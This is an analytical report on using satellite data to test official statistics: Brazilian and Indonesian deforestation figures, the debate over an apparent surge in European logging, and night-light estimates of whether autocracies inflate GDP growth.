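DETER, INPE's daily alert system for guiding inspectors, can show how much the different reporting years matter, because its alerts can be added up over any period. For August 2024 to July 2025, Brasil de Fato's *Deforestation drops 20% in Cerrado, rises 4% in Amazon over 12 months* (2025) reports a 4 percent rise in the area under alert. For calendar 2025, Paulo (2026), in *Desflorestação na Amazónia brasileira caiu 8,7% em 2025*, reports a fall of 8.7 percent. Changing the months moved the result by about 13 percentage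 points, but the calendar-year fall was still far short of 41 percent. Censipam, the government's operations centre for protecting the Amazon, recorded a similar fall of 10 percent in primary forest clearing for calendar 2025.

The alerts also show that the decline began in the second half of 2025. The area under alert rose 27 percent in the first half, to the 2,090 square kilometres given in Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation falls to 10-year low in first half of 2026* (2026). It then fell by about a third in the second half, calculated by subtracting the half-year figures from the annual ones. Most of those months belong to the next PRODES year, when deforestation fell 41.8 percent. However, fire inflated the first-half figure. Jornal Panorama Minas (2025) reports that forest fires caused 51 percent of the deforestation in the alerts for May 2025. The effects of fire and of the reporting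 year therefore overlap, and adding them together would count some of the same forest twice.

MapBiomas, a Brazilian network of charities, universities and technology firms, avoids both problems because it reports by calendar year and leaves out fire. Its analysts gather alerts from several systems, check each one against high-resolution images and redraw the boundaries. According to MapBiomas' *RAD 2025* (2026), clearing in the Amazon fell 23 percent, from 378,254 hectares in 2024 to 289,478 in 2025. This is close to the 24 percent fall in PRODES data when fire is excluded. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because MapBiomas gets some of its alerts from PRODES and DETER.

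For all of Brazil, MapBiomas reported a fall of 30 percent. Global Forest Watch found a fall of 25 percent after it lowered its canopy threshold from 30 to 10 percent to include sparsely wooded land and excluded fire. We can infer little about the Amazon from this close match, since savanna made up 51 percent of the area that MapBiomas recorded as cleared.

About 17 percentage points of the Amazon gap remain, and the most likely source is the Maryland map's figure for 2024. That year its non-fire loss rose 13 percent while the PRODES figure fell 31 percent, according to Global Forest Watch (2025). The rise came from patches smaller than 6.25 hectares, where loss increased by 30 percent, while loss in larger patches fell by 2 percent. Because there were record fires that year, the software may have classified some burned forest as cleared, which would inflate the 2024 figure and exaggerate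 the fall in 2025.

The two sources agree much better over several years. The table lists the yearly changes that Global Forest Watch published, including its comparison for 2023, and their product.

| Year | PRODES | Maryland, without fire |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −22% | −42% |
| 2024 | −31% | +13% |
| 2025 | −12% | −41% |
| All three years | −53% | −61% |

The three-year totals are approximate, because INPE later revised its estimates and the areas compared differed from year to year. But both sources show that annual clearing fell by more than half. Someone who looked at only one year might have accused Brazil of hiding a rise (in 2024) or thought it was understating its success (in 2025).

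The latest official rate has had less outside checking. ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026) reports 3,335 square kilometres for the year to July 2026, but Maryland's annual data for 2026 do not exist yet. IPAM's *Decline in Alerts Paves the Way for Zero Deforestation in the Amazon* (2026) reports a 36 percent fall in alerts over the same period, but those alerts also come from INPE. Imazon, a Brazilian research institute with its own alert system, recorded a 28 percent fall from August 2025 to June 2026, which supports the official finding of a decline but suggests a smaller one.

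### The 2019 dispute over INPE's figures

In July 2019, after INPE's alerts rose sharply, President Jair Bolsonaro told foreign journalists that the figures were false and suggested that INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão, might be working for a campaign group. Galvão publicly defended the data, and the government dismissed him in early August. The environment minister, Ricardo Salles, objected that some of the clearing in the latest alerts had happened in earlier months.

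Salles's criticism of the alerts had some merit. DETER is meant to help inspectors reach new clearings quickly, and cloud can delay a detection by weeks, so comparing single months is unreliable. INPE's alerts for July 2019 covered nearly four times the area of those for July 2018, while Imazon's own system showed a rise of 66 percent. The independent data therefore supported INPE's finding that clearing had increased, but not the size of the increase.

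The annual PRODES figures confirmed that deforestation had risen. They recorded 10,129 square kilometres for the year to July 2019, 34 percent more than the year before, and INPE published the first estimate of that rise while Bolsonaro was still president. According to ABC News, official data show that more than 45,000 square kilometres of the Amazon disappeared during his four years in office. The government had removed INPE's director, but this did not change the figures. It did stop imposing sanctions for illegal clearing that satellites had detected.

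INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026) rejects an allegation that PRODES has a high error rate. It says that a senior auditor reviews the entire map and that outside institutions assess its accuracy in the Amazon and the Cerrado savanna. The outside assessments are better evidence because the auditor works for INPE, which made the map. False detections have consequences for landowners, because the government has resumed sanctions based on satellite data and has proposed denying bank loans to properties with illegal deforestation.

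### Indonesia's official system

Indonesia's Ministry of Forestry runs a national forest monitoring system, SIMONTANA. Like PRODES, it relies on people who interpret satellite images by eye, and it counts only clearings of at least 6.25 hectares. Its year runs from July to June. It covers all 187 million hectares of the country's land, according to Hasyim (2025), in *Forestry Ministry*. SIMONTANA defines deforestation as the conversion of primary, secondary or plantation forest to non-forest, so it includes pulpwood plantations, which independent analysts usually leave out.

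For 2024, this produced at least five defensible figures:

| Figure for 2024 | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Official net deforestation | 175,400 |
| Maryland primary forest loss, limited to official forest and patches of at least 6.25 hectares | 189,500 |
| Official gross deforestation | 216,200 |
| Maryland primary forest loss, unfiltered | 258,800 |
| Natural forest loss according to Auriga Nusantara | 261,600 |

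The ministry subtracted 40,800 hectares of reforestation to get the lower, net figure, which appears in the headline of The Jakarta Post's *Deforestation climbed to 175,000 ha in 2024, ministry admits* (2025). Auriga Nusantara, an Indonesian environmental charity, publishes its own annual estimate.

Much of the difference comes from how each side defines forest. When Global Forest Watch overlaid Maryland's 2023 primary forest loss on the ministry's land cover map, 30 percent of the loss fell on land the ministry classed as farmland, shrubland or other non-forest, 60 percent on land it classed as secondary forest, and only 9 percent on land it classed as primary forest. A minister could therefore say, with the support of the ministry's map, that Indonesia had lost very little primary forest.

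Filtering brought the 2024 totals close together, but the trends still differed. Official gross deforestation rose 62 percent, from 133,800 hectares, while Maryland's figure fell 11 percent. Global Forest Watch suggests that the different reporting years may explain this, and tested the idea by counting alerts over both periods. Alerts rose 6 percent between the two July-to-June years and fell 10 percent between the two calendar years. The choice of reporting year can therefore turn a fall into a small rise, but it does not explain most of the 62 percent rise. The rest may reflect clearing in secondary and plantation forest, which Maryland's primary forest figure does not cover, or changes in how interpreters drew the official map.

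### The disputed surge of 2025

Auriga estimated that Indonesia lost 433,751 hectares of natural forest in 2025, 66 percent more than in 2024. *Next steps unclear after Indonesia's pledge to stop clearing forests* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reports that Auriga linked more than 78,000 hectares of this loss to government programmes for food and energy self-sufficiency. Global Forest Watch adjusted the Maryland data to cover similar forest and exclude patches smaller than 0.25 hectares, and arrived at 410,000 hectares, within 6 percent of Auriga's estimate.

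The same adjusted data show forest loss rising by 17 percent in primary forest and 20 percent in secondary forest, not by 66 percent. This implies a 2024 total of about 345,000 hectares, far more than the 261,600 that Auriga had reported. Between the two years, Auriga switched from Planet images to a deep-learning model that reads Sentinel-2 images. It also began updating its map of natural forest every year, so that regrowing forest is included. Forest loss in Indonesia did increase in 2025, but much of the reported surge probably came from the new method.

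Auriga's results are also not fully independent of Maryland's. Auriga Nusantara's *Status Deforestasi Indonesia 2025* explains that the search for clearings starts from the University of Maryland's monthly alerts. Auriga then examines a wider area around each alert, and its staff inspect every clearing larger than 1 hectare by eye. They also visited sites covering 49,321 hectares, about 11 percent of the total. These checks are good at removing false alarms, but if Maryland issues no alert near a clearing, Auriga is likely to miss it too.

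The Caravel's *Deforestation in Indonesia Dramatically Rose in 2025*, citing *The Jakarta Post*, reports that the forestry ministry disputed Auriga's total and put the loss at 166,000 hectares for the first nine months of the year. But in Mongabay's *Indonesia’s deforestation surges 66% in 2025, reversing years of decline* (2026), deputy forestry minister Rohmat Marzuki welcomed the findings and said the ministry was open to criticism. The forestry minister had told lawmakers in December 2025 that gross deforestation was on course to at least match 2024, the highest level since 2019.

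At the nine-month pace, the official total for 2025 would be about 221,000 hectares, roughly half of Auriga's. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, but nobody can repeat the matched comparison until the ministry publishes its full-year data. The ministry released its 2024 figures in March 2025, but it appears not to have published a full-year figure for 2025 by early October 2026, when the Indonesian press was still quoting Auriga.

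### Payments for reduced deforestation

Countries can also earn money based on their official forest figures. Under REDD+, a United Nations framework for rewarding countries that reduce forest loss, a country submits a reference level, usually its average emissions from deforestation over a past period. Donors can then pay for each tonne by which later emissions fall below that level.

Norway, the most important donor to Indonesia, offered it up to $1 billion in 2010, most of it dependent on results. Indonesia ended the agreement in 2021, complaining that Norway had not paid for Indonesia's past emission reductions. The two governments signed a new agreement in 2022, and Norway paid $56 million for about 11 million tonnes of avoided carbon dioxide emissions, or $5 a tonne. Norway was also the largest donor to Brazil's Amazon Fund, whose donations depended on falls in the PRODES rate. It suspended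 payments in August 2019 in a dispute over how Bolsonaro's government was running the fund.

When a country is paid for reducing deforestation below a reference level, a small error in either figure can greatly increase the payment it can claim. Suppose the reference level is 500,000 hectares a year and the country actually clears 450,000, a reduction of 50,000. If it reports clearing only 400,000, it understates its deforestation by 11 percent but doubles the reduction for which it can claim payment. Overstating the reference level by 50,000 hectares would have the same effect, and a country could do that without false data by choosing a past period with unusually heavy clearing.

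A World Resources Institute working paper, *Comparing Global and National Approaches to Estimating Deforestation Rates in REDD+ Countries*, compared the deforestation estimates in 33 national and subnational reference levels with Maryland's tree cover loss data. It found that, across all the countries together, the Maryland data were an "unbiased proxy" for reported deforestation, even without adjusting for national definitions. Individual countries' estimates did differ from the map. According to the paper, filtering would probably reduce the gap in many cases, but in others the reasons for it were unclear.

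On average, countries' figures did not exceed Maryland's, which suggests that most countries had not inflated their reference levels. But Maryland's figure measures tree cover loss, which also includes logging and fire, so it tends to be higher than true deforestation and could hide some inflation. The average also doesn't show whether any particular country inflated its level. The World Resources Institute, which runs Global Forest Watch, has an interest in showing that global data work well.

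The payments create a motive to misreport, but the comparisons for Brazil and Indonesia provide no good evidence that either government acted on it. Indonesia's official figure for 2024 was higher than the matched satellite figure and rose steeply while the Maryland figure fell, the opposite of what a ministry seeking payment would want. In Brazil, the known pressure on the figures was political and came from a president who showed little interest in keeping Norway's money.

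Open maps make some kinds of misreporting harder. INPE publishes the location of each clearing, so officials who wanted to hide a large one would have to leave it off a public map, and anyone could still find it in free Sentinel-2 images. Donors also know that definitions can change the result. *Record High Tropical Forest Loss in 2024*, from Norway's forest initiative NICFI, explains that some estimates for Brazil leave out fire and selective logging.

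But a map of forest loss cannot verify the whole payment claim. Norway paid for tonnes of carbon dioxide, and converting hectares to tonnes requires an estimate of the carbon each hectare held before clearing. If officials assume 200 tonnes of carbon per hectare where the forest held 150, they overstate the avoided emissions by a third, even if every clearing on the map is correct. Testing that assumption requires measuring trees in the field.

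## Europe's reported logging surge: when the satellite record was wrong

In Brazil, the Maryland map and the official figures agreed much better over several years than over one. But comparing longer periods does not help if detection of felled forest on the map improves partway through. This happened in Europe, where a team at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) used the map to report a surge in logging after 2015.

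In 2020, *Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015*, by Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues, reported that the area harvested each year in 26 EU countries was 49 percent higher in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015, and that the harvested biomass (the weight of the trees) was 69 percent higher. Sweden and Finland accounted for more than half of the increase in area. Official statistics showed a much smaller rise in Europe's timber harvest, about 6 percent according to *Concerns about reported harvests in European forests* (Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues, 2021).

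The finding mattered politically because the EU was preparing a new forest strategy. Ceccherini and colleagues thought the most likely cause was demand for wood, possibly encouraged by EU policies on renewable energy, but they could not prove it. The Joint Research Centre's policy brief *Recent and abrupt increase in forest harvesting in Europe* attributes the trend mostly to more intensive forest management. According to sciencenorway.no's *Has there really been a recent increase in logging*, a leaked draft of the strategy later raised the possibility of banning clear-cutting, the usual way of harvesting in the Nordic countries.

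### How the JRC team measured logging

Ceccherini and colleagues added up the pixels the map showed as lost each year, removed losses from fires and major storms, and treated the rest as harvest. For each country, they chose the canopy threshold that brought the mapped forest area closest to the government's reported figure.

To remove fires, they used a European database of burned areas, which covers about 75 to 80 percent of the land that burns in the EU. For storms they used a statistical rule. They divided Europe into grid cells 0.2 degrees on a side, calculated the share of forest that each cell lost every year, and set a limit for each cell:

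Storm limit = median annual loss + 3 × median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance between one year's loss and the median. If a cell usually loses 1 percent of its forest a year, with a deviation of 0.2 percentage points, its limit is 1.6 percent. The rule excludes a year with a 3 percent loss as a storm year. But if bark beetles raise the loss to 1.5 percent for three years running, the rule counts all the dead trees as harvest. Without the corrections for fire and storms, the rise in harvested area would have been about 60 percent instead of 49.

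The team also tested the map by examining high-resolution images of 620 patches of mapped loss from 2012 and another 620 from 2017. Every patch came from land the map already showed as felled, so the team could detect false alarms but not logging that the map had missed. Ceccherini and colleagues wrote that they "did not attempt to quantify the omission errors". They found that the map was more accurate in 2017 than in 2012. They also knew that its method had changed in 2011, so they started their main comparison in that year.

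### How better detection can look like more logging

Suppose that foresters cut exactly 100,000 hectares every year. At first the map detects 60 percent of the felling, and after an improvement in the software it detects 90 percent. Ignoring false alarms, the mapped area is the true area multiplied by the detection rate:

- Before the improvement: 100,000 × 0.60 = 60,000 hectares
- After the improvement: 100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000 hectares

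The map shows a 50 percent rise although logging has not changed. Every felled patch on the map may be real, in which case an inspector who visited them all would find no error. Improved software may also detect older clearings that the earlier version missed and date them to the wrong year, which can exaggerate the rise further.

Palahí and colleagues argued that most of Europe's surge was due to changes in the Maryland map, which one of them, Peter Potapov, had helped to create. They wrote that the map had become more sensitive from 2013, with a major improvement in 2015, and was now better at detecting selective logging and damage from wind, fire and insects. Similar jumps appeared after 2015 in the map's data for forests in Asia and North America, where EU policy could hardly be the cause. In Italy, Ceccherini's estimates of harvested area rose and fell with the map's accuracy (r² = 0.69),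 which other researchers had measured against logging sites mapped in the field.

They also objected to counting pixels without correcting for missed losses. The problem was especially serious in Sweden and Finland, where two-thirds of the harvested area comes from thinning, which removes some trees and leaves the rest to grow. If the map had begun to detect thinning that it used to miss, it would show more harvest in the two countries that dominated the result.

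Finally, Palahí and colleagues showed that many of the places where harvesting had supposedly surged had known natural damage, including bark beetle outbreaks in the Czech Republic, insect attacks in Spain, and storm damage in Germany, Poland and Austria. Foresters often cut down dead or damaged trees to sell the wood, so some of this land was logged, but not because demand for wood had risen.

In *Quantifying forest change in the European Union*, Wernick, Ciais and colleagues (2021) questioned the choice of periods. Economies were growing in 2016–2018, and demand for wood is high at such times. The five earlier years used for comparison are a small part of a harvest cycle that lasts decades. National data for Sweden and Finland showed harvests rising by 10 to 11 percent between the two periods.

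### The JRC team's reply

Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues (2021), in *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al*, accepted that the map's software had changed, but said that its producers had not documented the 2015 change. The notes for the version current at the time mentioned only the 2011 change, and Global Forest Watch had stated that one algorithm covered 2011 to 2018. The JRC team had therefore followed the published instructions. However, in a later rejoinder, Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues quoted a more general warning from the producers' 2015 notes that images from the new Landsat 8 satellite might make the map more sensitive and its yearly figures less consistent.

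The reply also argued that a software change should have affected every region alike. In Global Forest Watch's data, tree cover loss from forestry rose by 59 percent in the EU but by an average of only 15 percent in Canada, China, Russia and the United States. Within the EU, only 10 of the 26 countries showed a statistically significant increase.

This argument assumes that the software became more sensitive by the same amount everywhere. WRI now says the method for 2015–2017 used "regionally and locally calibrated models", which could have improved detection more in some places than in others. The effect of better detection would also depend on how much logging the map had been missing in each region. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that logging in Europe surged.

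The JRC team had a better answer on natural damage. For 15 EU countries, official records of wood salvaged from damaged forests rose from 41.7 million cubic metres a year in 2011–2015 to 66.6 million in 2016–2018. The team's own estimates were much lower, at 6.3 million and 31.7 million, but they rose by almost the same amount, about 25 million. The storm rule had missed much of the damage in both periods without greatly distorting the change between them. Changing sensitivity was the more serious problem because it affected one period more than the other.

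### Estimating area from reference points

The standard remedy for pixel counting is to estimate the area from a random sample of reference points. In a stratified sample, the analyst draws those points separately from each stratum, here the land that the map shows as felled and the land that it shows as standing forest. The estimate is:

Felled area = A₁ × p₁ + A₂ × p₂

A₁ is the area mapped as felled, and p₁ is the share of points there that really were felled. A₂ is the area mapped as standing forest, and p₂ is the share of points there where the map missed felling. The first product removes the false alarms and the second adds the missed felling. With n₁ and n₂ points in the two strata, the standard error is:

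√[A₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/(n₁ − 1) + A₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/(n₂ − 1)]

Stratifying matters because felling is rare. If 1 percent of a forest is felled each year, 1,000 points scattered at random would include about ten in felled areas. An analyst who samples the mapped clearings separately can examine hundreds.

Suppose the country in the invented example has 10 million hectares of forest and all the mapped felling is real, so p₁ is 1. The analyst checks 5,000 points in the mapped forest for each year.

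| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped felling (hectares) | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Points where the map missed felling | 20 of 5,000 | 5 of 5,000 |
| Estimated missed felling (hectares) | 39,760 | 9,910 |
| Estimated total (hectares) | 99,760 | 99,910 |

In the sample, the estimated change is close to zero, give or take about 20 percentage points, rather than a 50 percent rise. The margin is wide because the standard errors are about 8,900 hectares in the first year and 4,400 in the second.

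Ceccherini and colleagues took a sample of this kind for Sweden and Finland. Interpreters used aerial photographs and very sharp satellite images to examine 1,846 points on land mapped as felled and 3,491 on land mapped as forest. To exclude thinning, they counted a pixel as harvested only if it had lost more than half its tree cover. The rows for confirmed and missed felling follow from the accuracy figures in the reply.

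| Sweden and Finland | 2011–2015 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped felling (hectares) | 1,906,000 | 1,761,000 |
| Share confirmed | 84% | 75% |
| Confirmed felling (hectares) | 1,607,000 | 1,322,000 |
| Missed felling (hectares) | 327,000 | 246,000 |
| Estimated total (hectares) | 1,934,000 | 1,568,000 |
| Estimated total per year (hectares) | 387,000 | 523,000 |

The pixel count had shown a rise of 54 percent in these two countries. The sample gave an estimate of 35 percent, plus or minus 16 percentage points. Ceccherini and colleagues concluded that the map's greater sensitivity explained about a third of the original rise and that clear-cutting had still increased substantially.

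Their revised figure depends on very few points. The published proportions imply that interpreters found missed felling at only about 24 of the 3,491 forest points for 2011–2015, each representing about 13,600 hectares. Ten more such points would have cut the estimated rise from 35 to 26 percent. The researchers acknowledge in their reply that missed felling is hard to estimate reliably when it covers so little land.

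### The test against field plots

In *Harvested area did not increase abruptly* (2022), Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues compared the map with more than 120,000 field observations from 44,000 small plots in the national forest inventories of Sweden and Finland. Crews return to these plots every five years and record any logging. The researchers calculated the map's detection rate as the share of the felled area recorded by the crews that the map had also recorded.

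Up to 2015, the map detected about 60 to 70 percent of logging, according to sciencenorway.no. After 2015, the detection rate rose abruptly for both final felling (mainly clear-cuts) and thinning. If the map started at 65 percent, better detection of the same felling would produce a 49 percent rise only if the rate reached 97 percent. But the map also began to show far more thinning, which added to the apparent rise because Ceccherini and colleagues had counted it as clear-cutting.

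Breidenbach and colleagues then estimated what the map would have shown after 2015 if its detection rate had stayed the same, and the abrupt increase disappeared. They put the original study's rises at 54 percent for Finland and 36 percent for Sweden, probably measured from a different baseline than the JRC's joint figure of 54 percent. They calculated that these figures overestimated the rise by 188 percent in Finland and 851 percent in Sweden, which implies true rises of about 19 percent and 4 percent.

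The field test and the JRC's sample disagree on whether the map's detection rate changed. In the JRC's sample, the map detected 83 percent of clear-cutting in the first period and 84 percent in the second. Breidenbach and colleagues blame the way the JRC team dated the felling. Interpreters identified clear-cuts in photographs but dated them with Landsat data, which might place an early clear-cut in the later period. Breidenbach and colleagues also considered it circular to use Landsat data to check a map made from Landsat data.

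The field plots have weaknesses too. Crews who visit every five years cannot always tell which year the trees were cut, so the researchers used the map's date where the map had also recorded the loss. The estimates of final felling for 2018 have standard errors of 16 to 17 percent, and the corrected totals still include some thinning and false alarms. Some of the researchers work for the institutes that run the two inventories, so they were partly defending their own organisations' data.

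Even so, the field test is the stronger evidence on whether the map became more sensitive. A crew on a plot can see that the trees are gone whether or not the satellite recorded the loss, and the test includes far more observations of forest that the map might have missed. The researchers also published their data and code, so the JRC team could check the calculations.

Harvest statistics are a third kind of evidence that supports them. Countries usually compile these from production figures supplied by timber users, which come from neither satellites nor field plots, according to *Harvested forest area in Europe did not increase abruptly* from NIBIO, the Norwegian institute where Breidenbach works. The statistics showed a moderate increase in Finland and no change in Sweden.

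### Could both the map and the official statistics be right?

The JRC team maintained that its results did not necessarily contradict the official statistics, because the map mostly detects clear-cuts while the statistics cover all logging. In *Note on the JRC Nature paper on harvest*, Grassi, Cescatti and Ceccherini added that some critics had confused the units. The study reported harvest in tonnes of felled trees, including bark and the parts left in the forest, whereas official statistics usually give cubic metres of wood removed, without bark. After conversion, the JRC's harvest figure was about half the official total, which is plausible if clear-cuts supply 45 to 50 percent of the EU's wood.

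This explains the difference in totals but not in trends. Suppose clear-cuts supplied half the wood in 2011–2015. If their output then rose by 69 percent while other logging stayed the same, the total harvest would have risen by about 35 percent. For the total to rise by only 6 percent, other logging would have had to fall by more than half. Even if the 69 percent is reduced by a third, as the JRC's correction suggests, other logging would still have had to fall by about a third.

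Official statistics may also be incomplete, since reported uses of wood in the EU exceed reported supplies by up to 20 percent. But a constant gap would not hide a surge. Ceccherini and colleagues acknowledged that the disagreement over trends probably remained largely unresolved even after their correction.

Logging probably increased, but by much less than the study reported. Bangor University's *Is forest harvesting increasing in Europe?*, which summarises the critics' case, accepts that harvesting rose. It is still uncertain how much clear-cutting increased across the EU, because both detailed tests covered only Sweden and Finland.

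### Using the map to judge trends

The University of Maryland now tells users that the map is a largely viable indicator of relative trends but that comparing any two periods requires care. It lists changes in the software and in the number of satellite images as causes of inconsistency, and suggests smoothing the data, for example with a three-year moving average.

Ceccherini and colleagues had already averaged over three and five years. Averaging reduces random variation from year to year, but it cannot remove a lasting change in sensitivity. In the invented example, a three-year average would rise from 60,000 hectares to 70,000, 80,000 and then 90,000. The false increase would be just as large and would look more like a real trend.

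The producers also recommend a direct solution to the problem, which is to use the map to define the strata for a random sample and estimate the area from that sample. They describe their yearly updates as steps towards a version 2.0 that will be more consistent from 2000 onwards. Cescatti, Grassi and Ceccherini (2021), in *JRC’s Nature paper on harvested forest area*, object that sampling is too expensive and complex for routine monitoring, and want a consistent, well-documented map instead. The cost is a real obstacle, since sampling more than 5,000 points in only two countries still left a margin of 16 percentage points.

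Before accusing a government of hiding a rise in logging, an analyst needs to know what share of logging the maps detected in both periods. If the earlier maps missed more, an accurate recent map will make the increase look larger than it was. The analyst should also check whether the jump coincides with a change in satellites or software, and whether it appears in places the government does not control. Other estimates from images need the same caution. For example, a data centre can appear to grow when analysts correct a misclassified cooling unit.

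Satellite estimates can also be checked against records of something that must change with the felled area, such as timber production. Sweden could not have clear-cut far more forest of the usual density without producing far more timber, and its timber statistics showed no such increase. If they had, the satellite finding would have been much harder to dismiss. A government could still be hiding losses when the satellite trend is steady, because a fall in the detection rate can conceal a real increase in felling.

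## Growth figures and power-plant emissions: testing for deliberate misreporting

The dispute over European logging was about how well a map detected felling, and neither side had to show that anyone had lied. Showing that a government or company misstated a figure on purpose is harder, because a gap between the figure and a satellite estimate can also have innocent causes. Some researchers therefore compare groups. They identify those with a stronger motive to misreport, such as factories facing a new fine or governments paid for avoided deforestation, and test whether their figures differ more from the satellite estimates than everyone else's do.

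Suppose factories report emissions that average 10 percent below a satellite estimate because the satellite also picks up traffic. The government then introduces a fine that applies to half of the factories. Reports from the factories subject to the fine drop to 30 percent below the estimate, while the others stay at 10 percent. Traffic cannot explain the extra 20 points if it affects both groups equally. But anything else that changed only for the factories subject to the fine could, so most of the work in such a study goes into ruling out other explanations.

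### Night lights and economic output

Economists have applied this test to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Satellites can't observe GDP directly, but people need light for nearly everything they consume in the evening, and they use more of it as their incomes rise. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) used this relationship to estimate growth from satellite images of lights at night.

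The data came from US Air Force weather satellites designed to detect moonlit clouds. Each satellite passes over every place between 8:30 and 10 in the evening. Government scientists discard nights affected by moonlight, cloud, the northern lights or forest fires, which leaves about 39 nights a year for a typical pixel, and average the rest. Each pixel covers a little under a square kilometre at the equator and has a brightness between 0 and 63.

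Brightness is a poor guide to how rich a country is. Bangladesh is on average twice as bright as Canada, because most of Canada is empty. Henderson and colleagues therefore compared each country with itself over time:

ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + ψ × ln(light) + error

Because GDP and light are both in logarithms, ψ (psi) is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in GDP that goes with a 1 percent change in light. The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as how much of their street lighting they leave on. The year effect absorbs changes that happened everywhere at once, such as a new satellite with different settings. For 188 countries between 1992 and 2008, ψ was 0.277, so a country whose light grew by an extra 10 percent typically reported about 2.7 percent more GDP. Over the long run, from 1992–93 to 2005–06, the elasticity was 0.32, and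 growth in light explained 28 percent of the variation in reported growth.

The elasticity is well below 1 mainly because light is a noisy measure. Henderson and colleagues estimated that in low- and middle-income countries, true growth of 1 percent raises light by slightly more than 1 percent. But light also changes for other reasons. For example, extra steel production adds more visible light than extra software production of the same value. Their estimates imply that nearly two-thirds of the variation in light growth among these countries was unrelated to output.

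A mismatch between reported growth and night lights proves little about a single country. Myanmar reported growth of 10 percent a year over this period, while its lights implied 3.3 percent. Burundi reported that its economy was shrinking by 0.7 percent a year, while its lights implied growth of 2.9 percent. Henderson and colleagues thought Myanmar's regime might well have exaggerated, and they pointed to civil war as a reason for Burundi's poor statistics, but they based both explanations on the countries' politics, not on the lights. They used the satellite data to improve the official figures rather than to accuse anyone. For the 30 countries with the weakest statistics, they averaged the two sources, giving the official figure a weight of 48 percent and the lights 52 percent. For countries with better statistics, they gave the official figure 85 percent.

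### Do autocracies exaggerate their growth?

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used the same kind of data to look for lying. All governments benefit from reporting high growth, but autocracies face fewer checks when they exaggerate it. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of the study, the sample covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Martinez measured how autocratic each one was with the Freedom in the World index, which the American organisation Freedom House publishes. In simplified form, the regression is:

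ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + a × ln(light) + b × autocracy + c × [autocracy × ln(light)] + error

The coefficient c measures how much the elasticity changes with the type of government. If c is zero, the same growth in light corresponds to the same reported growth everywhere. Martinez found that c was 0.022 per point on the index, so the same growth in light corresponded to higher reported growth in less free countries.

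Martinez looked at the slope because careless statistics and deliberate exaggeration affect it differently. If a statistical office makes random errors, its GDP figures scatter more widely around the line that relates them to light, but the slope stays the same. If officials multiply every year's true growth by 1.35, the slope rises by 35 percent. Consistent with this, Henderson and colleagues found no significant difference in slope between low- and middle-income countries with good statistics and those with bad ones.

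In this example with invented elasticities, two countries' lights grow equally fast:

| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in light | 10% | 10% |
| Elasticity of reported GDP | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Reported growth | 2.0% | 2.7% |

If the light reflects the same true growth in both countries, the autocracy's economy also grew by 2.0 percent, and its government overstated that growth by 35 percent, which is Martinez's main estimate of the average exaggeration. The 35 percent applies to the growth rate, not the size of the economy, but the error accumulates. After ten years at these rates, the autocracy's reported GDP would be about 7 percent too high.

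*Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, an earlier night-lights study by Magee and Doces, found that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The 0.7 points in the example fall within that range. Both studies use night lights as the benchmark, so any fault in it would affect both, and they support each other less than they seem to.

A steeper slope could still have an honest cause, so Martinez also tested whether it changed with the motive to exaggerate growth. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez reported that the difference between autocracies and democracies was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. The aid result is particularly telling because a government that has to look poor to qualify for aid has a reason not to exaggerate its growth,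 and it loses that reason once it no longer qualifies.

Martinez also broke GDP into its components. In an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, he said that autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that third parties can check, such as international trade, and mostly inflate public investment and government consumption. A trading partner publishes its own record of the same shipments, but nobody else records what a ministry spent. One would expect this pattern from officials who feared being caught. Honest reporting could also produce it, because real spending on an army or a rural road adds to GDP but produces little light.

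### Objections to the night-lights test

The older satellites' sensors saturate at a brightness of 63, so they cannot register further growth in a city centre that has already reached it. This happens mostly in rich, densely populated countries, many of which are democracies. If saturation hides growth in light in democracies, their reported GDP growth will look large relative to their measured growth in light, which would make autocracies seem more honest than they are. Saturation therefore probably didn't create Martinez's result. When Henderson and colleagues adjusted for saturated and unlit pixels, their elasticity hardly changed.

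Economic structure is a more serious problem. In Henderson and colleagues' data, the elasticity was about 0.18 in high-income countries and 0.32 elsewhere, although the difference was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Since rich countries are mostly democracies, a lower elasticity there could be mistaken for more honest reporting. Martinez found that the difference between regimes remained after accounting for income level, economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and access to electricity. These checks cover the obvious alternative explanations, but an unmeasured difference between regimes could still account for the result.

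Growth volatility might be such a difference. When true growth varies more between countries, noise in the light data matters less and the slope becomes steeper. On Henderson and colleagues' estimates for long-run growth, if true growth rates varied by about 30 percent more among autocracies, their slope would be 35 percent steeper even with honest reporting by every government. Volatility alone would not explain why the slope also changes with elections and aid, so those tests are more convincing than the 35 percent difference.

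Light is also a weak signal in farming areas. More than 99 percent of the pixels in Madagascar and Mozambique are unlit, so a good harvest there can raise GDP without adding visible light. *Which night lights data should we use in economics, and where?* (Gibson, Olivia and colleagues, 2021) shows that the older satellite data are a poor proxy for GDP outside cities in Indonesia, China and South Africa. *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (Gibson, 2021) reports that data from a newer sensor, VIIRS, had 80 percent more predictive power for GDP across 269 European regions. Further work by Gibson and co-authors shows that the elasticity varies with the sensor, the period, the size of the areas compared and whether they are metropolitan.

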